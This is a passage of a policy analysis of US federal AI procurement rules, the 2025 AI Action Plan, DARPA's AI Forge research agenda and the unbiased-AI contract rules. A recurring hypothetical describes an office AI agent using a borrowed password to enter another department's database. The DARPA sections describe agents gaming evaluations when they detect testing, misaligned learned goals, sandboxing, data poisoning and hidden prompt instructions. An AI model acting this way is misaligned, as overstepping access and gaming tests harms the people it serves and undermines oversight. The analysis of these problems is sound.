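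A general agent can also move in and out of the high-impact category without changing. If the office first uses it to arrange meetings, that use is not high-impact and the minimum practices do not apply. But the agent may have access to the same shared folder and be just as likely to use what it finds there.

### Buying a model before anyone knows its uses

OMB came closest to dealing with this problem in its first procurement memorandum, M-24-18, issued on 24 September 2024. Young (2024), in *Advancing the Responsible Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government*, recognised that agencies buy some generative AI for general purposes whose details are "infeasible to define prior to procurement". Because an agency cannot judge such a model by its use, the memorandum required contracts to make vendors document how they had trained and tested the model, the results of red-teaming, and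 what they had done about any problems.

OMB encouraged agencies to ask for test results in nine categories of risk, from weapons information to toxic language. One category, "Human-AI Configuration", includes "misalignment or mis-specification of goals" and "deceptive or obfuscating behaviors by AI systems", according to a footnote quoting NIST's guide to generative AI.

"Misalignment", in roughly the sense that researchers use, appeared in a footnote to a binding federal memorandum two years before the White House accord. The same footnote covers people who rely too much on a chatbot or become emotionally attached to it, and agencies did not have to request test results in this category. The rules applied to contracts that agencies put out to bid from 23 March 2025, and to renewals from about the same date. OMB withdrew the memorandum on 3 April, so it can have added the test results to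 only a few contracts.

*Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government* (M-25-22; Vought, 2025) replaced those rules. It has no section on generative AI, though it provides for separate guides on the subject. It also drops the earlier rule that contracts must, as far as practicable, require vendors to report serious malfunctions, normally within 72 hours.

A smaller wording change could matter for AI agents. M-24-18 suggested contract terms that would make vendors correct "any unwanted system behavior", while M-25-22 encourages agencies to have vendors correct "behavior defined as unacceptable". The benefits office had not defined borrowing a password as unacceptable, so under the newer wording the vendor might not have to correct it.

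M-25-22 kept other protections for buyers. Agencies must still use their own data for independent tests, and the vendor should not have access to those data. Contracts must prohibit vendors from training commercial models on non-public agency data without consent. Under M-24-18, contracts could not stop agencies from disclosing test results, but M-25-22 protects only disclosure inside the agency. In December 2025, OMB addressed the behaviour of purchased models again in M-26-04, a memorandum on unbiased AI.

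### How the memoranda use "align", "trust", "robust" and "control"

| Word | Examples | Sense |
|---|---|---|
| Align | Contracts should "align with" OMB's guidance (all four memoranda) | Administrative |
| | "Aligning with the Law", a heading about purchased AI (M-24-10) | Legal compliance |
| | "Misalignment" of goals (M-24-18, in a footnote) | The researchers' sense |
| Trust | "Public trust" (M-25-21, in its title and a section heading) | People's confidence in how the government uses AI |
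| | "Trustworthy AI" (M-25-21 and M-25-22) | A quality of the system, left undefined |
| Robust | Outputs that are "not robust" (M-24-10 and M-25-21) | Technical, left undefined |
| | Labels on AI-generated images that are "robust against relevant attacks" (M-24-18) | Technical |
| | "Robust collaboration" (M-25-22) | Strong or thorough |
| Control | "Controlling" dams and traffic systems (M-24-10) | What an AI system operates |
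| | "Software controls" (M-24-18); "controls on exports" (M-24-10 and M-25-21) | Security measures; trade restrictions |

When the memoranda discuss people's ability to direct or stop an AI system, they usually call it "human oversight, intervention, and accountability".

Most surprisingly, M-25-21 told agencies to "deploy trustworthy AI" and to prioritise systems that are "safe, secure, and resilient" only weeks after NIST had dropped "AI safety" from its research agreement. The administration evidently had no general objection to these words, and OMB was probably drawing on the wording of Trump's own Executive Order 13960 of 2020.

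### What agencies have reported

The inventories are the main public evidence of what agencies have done. Government Executive's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025* (2026) reports that the 2025 inventory lists 3,611 uses of AI at 56 agencies, 105 per cent more than the previous year's 1,757. ExecutiveGov's *Federal AI Use Cases Surge Past 3,600 as Agencies Scale Adoption* puts the previous year's total at about 2,133, which would make the increase 69 per cent.

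NASA accounts for between a fifth and just over a quarter of the government-wide increase in listed uses, depending on which total for 2024 is right. FedScoop reported that NASA listed 425 uses, an increase of roughly 2,260 per cent, which implies that it had listed only about 18 the year before. Valerie Wirtschafter of Brookings told FedScoop that the government-wide growth probably reflected both new uses and better reporting, as well as NASA.

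The Small Business Administration (SBA) did not consistently disclose its uses of AI as federal rules require, according to an audit by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits agencies for Congress. ExecutiveGov reported the finding in *GAO Says SBA Did Not Consistently Report AI Use Cases*.

A longer inventory doesn't show that agencies tested the systems on it. The high-impact entries matter most for judging that, and agencies must report them individually under OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2026). FedScoop found substantial variation in how agencies disclosed them. The variation might reflect real differences in the agencies' work. For example, more than half of the uses that the Justice Department listed, 170 in all, support law enforcement, according to Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government*.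 OMB presumes many such uses to be high-impact. But agencies may also be applying the definition differently, since it depends heavily on the words "principal basis".

FedScoop also reported that most of the listed uses were still in pilots or earlier stages. Many of these systems may therefore not yet have had to meet the minimum practices, even if their eventual use would be high-impact.

Agencies' plans for following M-25-21 were due by 30 September 2025. FedScoop found about 20 plans and 14 AI strategies across 22 agencies, with uneven progress on high-impact uses. This shows reasonable compliance with the duty to publish, but it is weaker evidence about agencies' practices.

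Federal agencies' use of generative AI was growing quickly when OMB removed its special rules for buying it. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025) found that total AI uses at 11 agencies rose from 571 in 2023 to 1,110 in 2024, while generative AI uses rose about ninefold. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (2026) warned that agencies were not collecting lessons from their AI purchases. The audit covered 13 purchases at the departments of Defense, Homeland Security and Veterans Affairs and the General Services Administration, according to Biometric Update's *GAO warns federal AI procurement is repeating the same mistakes*. Without a record of these lessons, an agency can't easily pass on a good testing clause to the next buyer. All four agencies agreed to start collecting lessons and to send them to the shared repository that OMB had ordered, CDO Magazine reported.

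## July 2025: America's AI Action Plan and "interpretability, control, and robustness"

On 23 July 2025, the White House published "Winning the Race: America's AI Action Plan", which Trump's Executive Order 14179 had called for in January. The word "safety" occurs only once in the plan's three main parts, in the phrase "safety-critical". But the plan recommends federal research on how to understand advanced AI and keep it under control. The agencies that took up this recommendation later named misaligned goals as one of the problems to solve.

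### A race with three pillars

In a post also titled *America's AI Action Plan*, a member of the team that worked on the plan listed its named authors as Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House science office, Trump's AI adviser David Sacks, and Marco Rubio, in his role as national security adviser. Kratsios's office led the work and had more than 10,000 public comments to draw on, according to the charter for the House Science Committee hearing *Advancing America's AI Action Plan* (2026).

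The introduction says that the United States is "in a race to achieve global dominance" in AI, and compares this to the space race. Whoever has the largest AI ecosystem, the authors argue, will set the world's standards and gain economic and military benefits. The plan has three pillars:

- **Innovation** covers deregulation, open models, worker training, scientific research and the government's own use of AI.
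- **Infrastructure** covers data centres, electricity and chip factories, and also cybersecurity and incident response.
- **International diplomacy and security** covers exports to allies, export controls against rivals, biosecurity, and tests of frontier models for national security risks.

Trump signed three executive orders the same day, on AI exports, permits for data centres, and the values expressed by models that agencies buy.

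In CNAS's *America's AI Action Plan* (2025), a commentary printed alongside the plan's text, Vivek Chilukuri saw a problem with the word "dominance". He pointed out that the plan also calls for allies to build on American technology, and that foreign governments already worry about depending on American cloud companies.

The idea of a race also affects which risks seem urgent, because delay itself becomes a danger. Ford (2025) noted in *White House Releases Artificial Intelligence Action Plan* that the plan treats AI dominance as a foundation of national security. On that view, officials can justify testing and security research as ways to win, while duties on developers look like a handicap. The plan says that Biden's Executive Order 14110 "foreshadowed an onerous regulatory regime". The word "foreshadowed" is apt because the order itself had required only reports from developers.

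### Risk in the introduction

The introduction names three principles that apply to all the pillars. AI should benefit American workers, and AI systems should be free from ideological bias. The government must stop malicious actors from misusing or stealing advanced technology, and "monitor for emerging and unforeseen risks from AI".

That last phrase is the plan's broadest statement about danger. Unforeseen risks would include a model that pursued goals nobody had given it, but also almost anything else. The phrase doesn't assign the monitoring to any agency.

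In its principle on ideological bias, the Action Plan says that AI tools shape how people consume information and so "must also be trustworthy". The word here mainly concerns whether a model's output is true, whereas NIST's framework had used it for seven characteristics, including safety, security and privacy.

### Why the plan wants to understand AI

The Action Plan's recommendation on research is headed "Invest in AI Interpretability, Control, and Robustness Breakthroughs". In AGORA's copy, it opens with the acknowledgement that "the inner workings of frontier AI systems are poorly understood". Engineers know in general how a large language model works, but often can't explain why it produced a particular output. This makes the model hard to predict, and therefore hard to use in defence or wherever "lives are at stake". The Action Plan concludes that with fundamental breakthroughs, the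 country could make fuller use of AI in national security.

A researcher worried about misalignment could start from the same admission and conclude instead that developers may build a powerful system that acts against people's wishes. The two arguments support many of the same experiments. But the plan's argument gives no reason to delay a poorly understood system that is already useful, and the same pillar also recommends a "try-first" culture across American industry.

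The military argument predated the plan. A month earlier, CNAS (2025) had urged agencies to fund ambitious projects on robustness, reliability and interpretability, partly because companies have too little commercial incentive to do some of this work. In the CNAS commentary on the release of the plan, Caleb Withers welcomed its recommendation. He thought the security agencies had a crucial role in showing developers there was demand for interpretable, controllable and robust systems.

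The plan proposes three actions:

1. The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds high-risk research for the military, should launch a technology programme with CAISI and the National Science Foundation (NSF).
2. The White House should make the three subjects a priority in its next strategic plan for AI research.
3. Several agencies and academic partners should organise a hackathon to test AI systems for "transparency, effectiveness, use control, and security vulnerabilities".

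None of the actions has a deadline or a budget.

### What the three words cover

The plan doesn't define interpretability, control or robustness. The most detailed official account came eleven months later in *AI Forge* (2026), DARPA's guide to the research programme it set up with NSF and CAISI. The guide lists 15 research challenges, five for each subject. The table compares its definitions with the shorter explanations in the House Science Committee charter.

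| Word | House Science Committee | DARPA | Examples of research |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interpretability | Understanding how AI systems work | Making the behaviour, decisions and effects of AI systems understandable to people | Finding the internal mechanisms that cause a decision; tracing an agent's plans |
| Control | Ensuring that AI systems remain in human control | Building systems that "reliably execute human intent" | Training models to ask when unsure; restricting what agents can reach; correcting them as they run |
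| Robustness | Withstanding attacks from adversaries such as China | Keeping a system's integrity and intended performance under deliberate attack | Limiting the harm from corrupted training data; resisting attackers who adapt |

**Interpretability.** Many current methods show only that some feature of the input was associated with an output. DARPA wants evidence of which mechanism inside the model caused a decision and how it will behave under stress. A researcher can look for this by altering the mechanism and checking whether the decision changes. DARPA also wants tools that generate explanations automatically, but warns that the explanations might be fluent but wrong, which would make people trust a system too much.

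For agents, the aim is to explain a whole sequence of actions. For example, the benefits agent may have used a borrowed password because it took the shared folder as permission, or it may have recognised that the password was off limits and used it anyway. The login records would look the same in both cases. With a reliable view of the agent's reasoning, investigators could tell which happened without the many repeated trials they would otherwise need.

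**Control.** DARPA's definition includes both people's ability to direct or stop a system and whether the system "reliably executes human intent", which is close to what most researchers would call alignment. The guide's first control challenge describes many AI failures as "failures of intent" and divides them into two kinds, both standard topics in alignment research.

In goal misspecification, the training objective doesn't capture what people wanted. An agent rewarded for every claim it closes might learn to refuse difficult ones. In goal misgeneralisation, a model learns something that works in training but fails in a new setting. If the agent was allowed to use every password it could reach during training, it might learn to use any password it finds. DARPA describes this as a learned capability that fails, but researchers more often use the term when the capability survives and the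 model uses it for the wrong goal. The guide's proposed remedy is a model that recognises the limits of its competence and stops to ask for guidance when the stakes are high.

Other challenges fit the stricter meaning of control. The one on sandboxes, closed environments that limit what software can reach, assumes that the agent may not be trustworthy, partly because of "internal misalignment, where the agent's learned goals diverge from operator intent". A well-designed sandbox would have kept the benefits agent out of the other department's database, regardless of what it believed about the password. Checking every action before it happens would be too slow, so DARPA suggests requiring prior approval only for high-stakes actions and auditing the rest.

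If an agent misbehaves within its permitted limits, operators might withdraw one of its tools or adjust the model's internal activity while it runs. DARPA also wants better tests, because capable agents can game an evaluation once they learn they are being tested. The new tests should look for deception and for goals that drift over time.

**Robustness.** The plan's heading uses the word "robustness", but the programme it proposes covers "adversarial robustness", which requires an attacker. A drone that misreads a road sign because of fog would not count, though it would under NIST's broader definition. The fraudster who hides instructions in a claim form would count, as would data poisoning, in which someone plants harmful examples in a model's training data. Nobody can check every document in a collection drawn from the internet, and a very small number of manipulated files can create a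 backdoor. DARPA therefore asks for ways to limit how much any suspect part of the data can influence the model.

### How much alignment research this includes

A good deal of alignment research fits under these headings, most of it under "control", and some people in the field noticed. *Announcing the next phase of AI Forge*, a post on *LessWrong*, a forum where researchers discuss alignment, reprinted a letter from the programme's manager, Matthew Marge, and called the work a crucial step towards getting alignment research into government and military use.

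Executive Order 14110 covered deception only as a capability and did not address what a model was disposed to do. The DARPA guide directly addresses a model's learned goals, but it is a research agenda, so it doesn't require an official to decide whether a particular model passes.

The guide's main omission is that it doesn't discuss whose intentions should count. It nearly always refers to the operator's intent, which is natural for a military customer because soldiers and software alike are supposed to follow the chain of command. But a system that perfectly carried out its operator's wishes would also serve an operator who wanted to break the law. None of the 15 challenges covers research on how a model should weigh an order against the interests of other people.

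The guide also calls for safeguards that barely affect performance. Sandboxes should guarantee containment "without degrading mission effectiveness", and live corrections should not reduce performance either. The description of the sandbox challenge is more realistic because it acknowledges trade-offs. The guide offers little help to a commander who must choose between a slower agent and one that is checked less closely.

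### Tests of American and foreign models

The plan treats evaluation mainly as a way to measure how well AI systems perform. It suggests that regulators explore using evaluations when they apply existing law, and calls for NIST to help agencies test AI for their own purposes. It also calls for secure testbeds, meetings of agencies and researchers at least twice a year, and work by the "NIST AI Consortium", a name NIST formally adopted ten months later.

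The plan addresses dangerous capabilities separately, in its pillar on diplomacy and security. It says the most powerful systems "may pose novel national security risks in the near future", through cyberattacks, through chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or explosive weapons, and through new security vulnerabilities. CAISI is to evaluate frontier models for these risks in partnership with their developers. The plan's unusual rationale is that American companies are ahead, so their models show which dangerous capabilities foreign adversaries will soon have.

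This is a good reason to test American models for weapons knowledge, which is just as dangerous in a foreign model. It is a weaker reason to test whether an American model evades its developer, and the plan doesn't ask for such tests. Like Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's instructions to CAISI, the plan calls for looking for "backdoors and other malicious behavior" in adversaries' systems. It also omits testing for system autonomy, which Biden had directed the institute to do in his 2024 memorandum. DARPA's programme could develop methods for detecting misaligned goals, but the plan doesn't direct CAISI to use them on new American models.

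The proposal on biosecurity is firmer. It would require every institution with federal research funding to buy synthetic DNA from suppliers that screen both the sequences and the customers. The plan calls for enforcing this requirement instead of relying on suppliers' own assurances. Biden's 2023 order introduced the basic requirement, so the plan strengthens one of his safeguards.

### Secure design and incident response

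The plan says that all AI in safety-critical or homeland security uses should be secure by design, robust and resilient. "Secure by design" means that engineers build in protection from the start instead of adding it after an attack. These systems should also detect changes in their own performance and raise an alert about possible attacks, such as data poisoning or the use of adversarial examples (inputs altered slightly to make a model fail).

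The only recommendations attached to this standard concern guidance and information sharing. The Department of Homeland Security would set up a centre for critical infrastructure operators to share warnings about AI threats. The Pentagon would keep refining its "Responsible AI" frameworks, although NIST had removed the term "responsible AI" from its research agreement four months earlier. The intelligence agencies would publish a standard on AI assurance, which means showing that a system can be relied on.

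The passage on incident response focuses less on attackers. It calls for planning to keep the effects on critical services small "if systems fail". Agencies would add AI to the federal playbooks for cybersecurity incidents, and their security officers would have to consult their Chief AI Officers. That consultation could help in the benefits case, where a security officer who found the unauthorised login might spend days looking for an intruder, while the Chief AI Officer might quickly suspect the office's own agent. In the CNAS commentary, Janet Egan welcomed the proposal and compared AI to nuclear energy, where a couple of major accidents undid decades of progress.

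### Deletions from NIST's risk framework

The plan also tells NIST to remove misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion from its risk framework. The framework is voluntary, so removing them would not change any company's legal duties. But many organisations use the framework as a list of things that can go wrong, so the deletions would affect what a careful company thinks to check.

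It is unclear how much NIST would have to remove. Even without mentioning misinformation, the framework would cover a chatbot that gives false answers, because such a chatbot isn't valid and reliable. It would be harder to cover a model that gives accurate answers but helps someone spread false stories about an election across a town. The instruction also doesn't mention fairness, one of the framework's seven characteristics of trustworthy AI, so NIST could delete its references to diversity and still tell companies to manage harmful bias.

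The deletions have little to do with misalignment, which had no entry in the framework. The plan proposes no additions, though adding an entry on misalignment would have been an obvious step given that the plan describes frontier systems as poorly understood.

### Eleven uses of "align"

Forms of "align" occur eleven times in the plan's introduction and three pillars. Five are in the passage on training workers, which calls for, for example, the "alignment of workforce investments" and apprenticeships that match employers' needs. The passage on the electricity grid proposes to "align financial incentives" with a stable power supply. Only one of the eleven uses describes a model, in the proposal to test Chinese models for Communist Party talking points.

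The other four concern diplomacy. The plan objects to international codes of conduct that "do not align with American values", and calls for the United States to "align incentives and policy levers" so that important allies adopt similar export controls. A section headed "Align Protection Measures Globally" adds that allies should follow American controls and not "backfill", or sell a rival the goods that American companies may not. To achieve "greater international alignment", the plan says the United States should respond to backfilling with tariffs and a rule that extends its controls to some foreign-made products.

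The plan backs alignment in this sense with penalties for allies whose export policies depart from Washington's wishes. It has no equivalent measure for domestic AI models that depart from their developers' wishes.

### Continuity or retreat?

Analysts who focused on the research and testing proposals saw a good deal of continuity. In *Seven key features of Trump's AI plan*, Americans for Responsible Innovation, the campaign group that had welcomed CAISI's new name, placed interpretability, control and robustness "at the heart" of the plan. It thought many of the provisions belonged to an emerging bipartisan consensus, but expected those on state laws and "objective" models to divide the parties. The House Science Committee charter supports the claim of consensus, finding that many recommendations from a bipartisan House task force matched the plan and that the evaluation proposals resembled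 a bill the committee had passed in 2024.

Others saw the plan as a retreat. In Brookings' *What to make of the Trump administration's AI Action Plan*, Raj Korpan wrote that it marked a troubling move away from "safe, accountable AI" towards rapid deployment led by private companies. He also accused the administration of gutting NSF while relying on it for much of the plan, including research on interpretable AI.

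Criticism also came from the right. The conservative American Enterprise Institute's article *America's AI Action Plan* (2025) praised the plan's ambition but said it overlooked several high-stakes gaps, listing interpretability and model behaviour first. "Overlooked" is too strong, because the plan does have a recommendation on interpretability. But it is fair to complain that one research programme without a budget was a small response to such a large admission.

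Both groups have a good case because they were judging different things. Most of the research and testing continued under Trump, and DARPA's involvement may have given research on control a stronger sponsor than it had under Biden. The 2024 memorandum had only directed eight agencies to prioritise research on safety and trustworthiness, without putting one in charge. But the plan did not replace the reports that Biden's order had required from developers, so officials would learn about new models only from companies that chose to cooperate.

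### What agencies had done by late 2026

White House officials expected agencies to carry out the plan within six to twelve months, according to the law firm Akin's summary, *White House Issues Long-Awaited AI Action Plan and Accompanying Executive Orders* (2025). In *America's AI Action Plan After One Year* (2026), the Wilson Center, a foreign policy think tank, counted 103 recommendations and checked their progress on 27 August 2026. Agencies had completed a public output for seven and partly carried out 54. Work was in progress on nine, and the Wilson Center could not verify the other 33 from public evidence. It noted that agencies had done best on recommendations they could fulfil by publishing a document.

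The White House acted on the research recommendation reasonably quickly. In September 2025 it sent agencies a memo on research priorities that included the "interpretability, controllability, and steerability of AI systems", according to Axios' *AI and quantum lead White House research priorities* (2025). Steerability usually means how readily a model follows directions about its aims and behaviour. The strategic plan for AI research took longer. In January 2026, the only progress on it cited in the House charter was a request for public comments from April 2025.

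DARPA held a workshop that month with eight frontier AI companies and the chief AI officers of more than 15 defence and intelligence agencies. It published its guide in June, along with a request for information that drew nearly 130 responses from universities, according to DARPA's *AI Forge* page. Marge's letter had mentioned one-year projects of $750,000 to $3 million or more. The first round capped each project at $1.5 million, according to *About AI Forge* by GovSignals, the company that runs the programme's website. Each university could submit one proposal and was expected to release its results under open-source licences.

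These sums are modest. If all 129 participating institutions had won the maximum, the first round would have cost about $194 million, excluding computing time, which the programme budgets separately. Only a selected group would get as far as presenting their ideas. By comparison, NSF contributed $380 million to a network of automated laboratories, another of the plan's recommendations. This supports part of Korpan's criticism, since NSF still had money for AI but put far more of it into using the technology than into understanding it.

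In August 2026, GovSignals listed no active projects and no published results. Since each project runs for 12 months, the programme could hardly have produced finished research by December. GovSignals' *Accelerating AI breakthroughs for national security* shows that by late November the programme's organisers had replaced the 15 challenges with nine new ones and added a fourth subject, AI assurance. The question for control research was now whether people could keep "effective authority over agents" as AI became more capable. One of the new challenges concerned AI systems that carry out research and development on their own.

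CAISI's evaluations are better documented. The Wilson Center listed CAISI reports on two Chinese models, DeepSeek V4 Pro and GLM-5.2. It also listed a preliminary assessment by CAISI and Britain's AI Security Institute of the hacking abilities of a third Chinese model, Kimi K3. The center found no public evidence of how agencies used the results in purchasing or in protecting infrastructure.

NIST had also published a first draft of guidance on threats to AI data centres. On biosecurity, the auditors found neither the stronger enforcement the plan had called for nor a system for DNA suppliers to warn one another about suspicious customers. The 2024 screening rules, under which suppliers vouch for their own compliance, were still in force.

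## July to December 2025: federal rules on the values that purchased models express

Trump signed three executive orders on the day the action plan came out. One of them, the White House's *Executive Order 14319* (2025), "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government", limits which large language models (LLMs) agencies may buy, based on the content of the models' answers. In January, Order 14179 had called for AI free of "ideological bias" without defining the phrase. The July order set out two principles and a penalty for vendors who ignore them.

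### Findings, examples and principles

In his findings, Trump blames ideology for making AI less accurate. The only ideology he names is diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI), which he calls "an existential threat to reliable AI", though AI researchers usually reserve "existential" for threats to humanity's survival. He says DEI in AI includes distorting facts about race or sex, manipulating how models represent people of different races or sexes, and building in concepts such as unconscious bias and systemic racism.

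He gives three examples without naming the models:

- One model changed the race or sex of the Pope, the Founding Fathers and Vikings in its images.
- Another refused to make images celebrating white people's achievements, but made them for people of other races.
- A third asserted that a user should not "misgender" someone even to prevent a nuclear apocalypse.

Two of these examples involve images, but the order's requirements apply only to models that generate natural-language responses, so an agency buying a simple image generator would not have to meet them.

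Agencies may buy only LLMs developed in line with two "Unbiased AI Principles". One of these, truth-seeking, requires LLMs to be "truthful in responding to user prompts seeking factual information or analysis". They must "prioritize historical accuracy, scientific inquiry, and objectivity" and "acknowledge uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory".

The ideological neutrality principle requires LLMs to be "neutral, nonpartisan tools that do not manipulate responses in favor of ideological dogmas", and its example of such a dogma is DEI. Developers may not "intentionally encode" partisan or ideological judgments in a model's answers unless the user asks for those judgments or can readily see them. A model may therefore write a socialist's speech for a user who asks for one. The exception also lets a developer keep a political judgment in its model if users can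 easily find out about it.

In AGORA's copy, the action plan likewise calls for federal AI to reflect truth "rather than social engineering agendas". It recommends contracts only with frontier developers "who ensure that their systems are objective and free from top-down ideological bias". That wording could exclude a company because of a model the government never wanted to buy. The order avoids this by judging only the model being offered, though it covers all LLMs, not just frontier ones.

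### How M-26-04 turned the principles into contract terms

The order gave the Office of Management and Budget (OMB) until 20 November to write guidance. OMB issued Memorandum M-26-04, *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025), three weeks late, on 11 December. It repeats the order's two principles but leaves out the words "such as DEI".

M-26-04 covers any LLM an agency buys, whatever the agency plans to do with it. OMB's April rules, by contrast, had reserved their minimum practices for high-impact uses. The planned use still affects how much a vendor has to disclose:

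| Agencies must request from every LLM vendor | Agencies may also request |
|---|---|
| An acceptable use policy | System prompts, the standing instructions that a model receives along with each user's question |
| Summary documents on the model, the system or its data | The kinds of output that filters block |
| Guides for users | Results and methods of the vendor's own bias tests |
| A way for users to report outputs that violate the principles | Any training done abroad, changes made to satisfy foreign regulators, and a reseller's modifications |

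Most vendors could meet the minimum with documents they already publish. The evidence that would best reveal a political slant, such as the system prompt and the test results, is optional. OMB also told agencies to avoid, where practicable, demanding model weights.

The terms apply to every solicitation or order for an LLM after 11 December 2025. Where practicable, agencies should also add them to existing contracts, at the latest before extending a contract. Agencies had until 11 March 2026 to update their purchasing policies. The memorandum expires after two years unless OMB extends it.

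M-26-04 doesn't specify how many slanted answers amount to a breach, or how slanted they must be. It advises agencies to make the requirements "material to eligibility and payment", so that they can terminate a contract if the vendor refuses to correct a problem they have identified. Under the order, the vendor must first have a reasonable period to fix the problem, so a single bad answer would rarely be enough to lose a contract. If the vendor fails to fix the problem and the agency ends the contract, the vendor pays to remove the system.

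The main exceptions are national security systems, models under free open-source licences, and AI that a contractor uses incidentally for its own administration. OMB still encourages agencies to apply the rules to national security systems and to check open-source models before using them.

### A chatbot that favours nuclear power

The Department of Energy's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2026), a letter to its contracting officers dated 8 May, includes a complete contract clause. Suppose a company sells the department a chatbot for the public under this clause. The company licenses the model from a developer and adds a system prompt that includes the line "Encourage users to see nuclear power as the way forward." A user asks whether the country should build more nuclear plants. The chatbot says yes and gives four reasons and no objections.

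Under the order alone, the company would have a reasonable defence. The order told OMB to let vendors meet the transparency requirement for ideological judgments by disclosing the system prompt or similar documents, so the company could publish its prompt and keep the line. It could also argue that support for nuclear power is not an ideology.

The department's clause is stricter. Unless a user explicitly asks for a particular perspective, default answers may not promote or disadvantage "any political party, ideology, or viewpoint". Support for nuclear power is a viewpoint, whether or not it is an ideology, so publishing the prompt would not be enough to comply. The company must describe the prompt if the department asks, and explain how its changes to the developer's model are likely to affect bias.

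The clause also requires tests, including "prompt-pair" tests where feasible, in which an evaluator sends the model two matching requests, such as one for the best case for building nuclear plants and one for the best case against. Suppose the company tries 200 pairs. In 150, the two answers are about equally thorough, and in the other 50, one side gets a much fuller answer. If the model had no overall slant, each side should get the fuller answer in about 25 of those 50. If the pro-nuclear side gets it in 45, the difference is very unlikely to be due to chance.

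The department could then send a notice of non-compliance. The company would have a set period to correct the problem at its own expense, probably by deleting the line and running the test again. If the company failed to do so, the department could withhold payment, suspend parts of the service, record the failure in the company's performance evaluations or end the contract. If the remaining slant came from the developer's model, the company could add balancing instructions but probably couldn't retrain the model.

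A factual question is harder to handle under these rules. Suppose another user asks whether coal kills more people than nuclear power per unit of electricity. It does, by a wide margin, so a truthful answer weakens the case for coal. Replying that experts disagree would sound neutral but mislead the user. The clause doesn't specify whether truth or neutrality takes priority, though a sensible official would choose truth.

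### What agencies and vendors did in 2026

The Energy Department's clause covers AI systems generally, not just LLMs, but exempts the contracts under which outside organisations run its laboratories. It also requires vendors to test for "systematic ideological, demographic, or viewpoint bias". Unfair treatment of groups of people was the concern of Biden's order, while this clause implements an order against "woke" AI, but the department evidently saw no conflict between testing for demographic bias and testing for ideological bias.

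The General Services Administration (GSA), which arranges purchases for much of the government, took longer and made more changes. It published a draft clause, *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), in March. *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data-Safeguarding Requirements* (Pullin, Kramarczyk and Robbins, 2026) compares that draft with the June revision, and *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (Will, 2026) describes the final text.

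| | March draft | June draft | Final clause, effective 19 October |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vendor's duty | Make "commercial efforts" to follow both principles | "Ensure" that the model follows both | Make "reasonable efforts" towards factual, accurate and objective answers |
| Neutrality | No manipulation in favour of dogmas, with DEI as the example | No manipulation in favour of any "ideological dogma", whether through training data, fine-tuning or system prompts | Most of the wording removed |
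| Government tests | GSA may keep its benchmarks secret | GSA must reveal them if it penalises a vendor for bias | Tests may still look for "unsolicited ideological content" |
| Cost of removing a system after termination for cause | Vendor pays reasonable costs | Vendor pays up to a cap set in advance | Vendor pays up to 25 per cent of the affected order |

The March draft would also have barred AI systems from refusing federal requests because of a vendor's "discretionary policies". Federal requests would therefore have overridden the limits a developer had chosen for its own model, although GSA added that the provision would not require retraining. GSA dropped the provision in June.

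The March draft followed the government's public break with the AI company Anthropic, as the law firm Burr & Forman noted in *GSA Releases Draft AI Clause Ahead of Upcoming MAS Refresh*. A federal appeals court later backed the Pentagon's removal of Anthropic from its supply chain. The ruling rested on a supply-chain security law, not the neutrality rules, according to Law360's *DC Circ. Anthropic Ruling Could Chill Contractor Speech*.

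The final clause applies only where an LLM is a material feature of what the government is buying, according to the law firm Wiley's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*. Vendors must report a material violation within 72 hours. Most references to the principles were removed, and Jessica Tillipman, who teaches procurement law at George Washington University, responded with "Hallelujah" (Will 2026, *‘Hallelujah’*). She thought the changes showed that the requirement was technically and contractually unworkable. Vendors must still hand over documents and testing methods tied to the principles on request.

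The Pentagon issued guidance on 20 October, seven months after OMB's deadline for new purchasing policies. *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements* (Harper, 2026) reported that compliance is mandatory but that each part of the department may adapt the templates to the purchase and its risks. A June 2026 memorandum covers national security, which M-26-04 exempts, and lets agency heads end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against the memorandum's policies. These can include companies the government considers ideologically biased, according to the *AI Policy Newsletter* (2026).

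### Vagueness, viewpoints and technical limits

In August 2026, the privacy group EPIC (2026) and three other civil liberties organisations asked GSA to drop the principles from its clause. They objected that GSA hadn't explained how a developer should implement or measure terms such as "objectivity", so officials could decide for themselves what complied and press developers to change their models for political reasons. The campaign group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) had raised a similar worry about the action plan, though it thought disclosure could help the public understand AI outputs.

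The order partly anticipated this objection by telling OMB to "avoid over-prescription" and to let vendors comply in different ways. That is sensible for methods, since detailed federal instructions for producing neutral answers would probably be worse. But loose wording also gives the officials who judge compliance more discretion, and vendors can't know in advance how they will use it.

Others object to the government judging viewpoints at all. Writing for Brookings, Sorelle Friedler argued that the action plan interferes with private companies' decisions about speech, because every AI company has to decide what its systems may generate. The administration replies that it is only acting as a customer. The order states that the government should be "hesitant to regulate" models in the private market, but has an obligation not to buy ones that sacrifice accuracy to ideology. Michael Kratsios,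 the president's science adviser, said that AI must reflect "truth and objectivity, not top down ideological bias", according to Nextgov's *White House unveils AI action plan targeting regulation and ‘ideological bias’* (2025).

A customer may refuse to pay for a chatbot that campaigns for a party. But Trump went well beyond purchasing when he urged "all American companies" to reject "poisonous Marxism" in their technology, as Axios reported in *Trump signs executive order to bar "woke" AI from federal dollars* (2025). A developer that sells one model to all its customers might also change it for all of them to keep its federal business. Friedler's objection is strongest against the order, whose three examples all point in the same political direction, and weaker against M-26-04, which names no ideology.

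Vendors mostly complained that they could not guarantee compliance. *Revised GSA AI clause hasn't fully calmed industry concerns, comments show* (Will, 2026) reported that GSA received more than 75 comments on its June draft. Palantir, which sells software that runs other companies' models, called it "irrational" to hold a platform responsible for everything a third party's model does, and asked GSA to withdraw the rule. A coalition of contractors wrote that such firms "cannot as a general matter guarantee model neutrality". The Business Software Alliance asked GSA to require only "commercially reasonable efforts".

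The administration largely conceded this point. The order directed OMB to account for technical limitations, and OMB advised agencies to consider how close a vendor is to the model's developer. GSA's final clause required only reasonable efforts.

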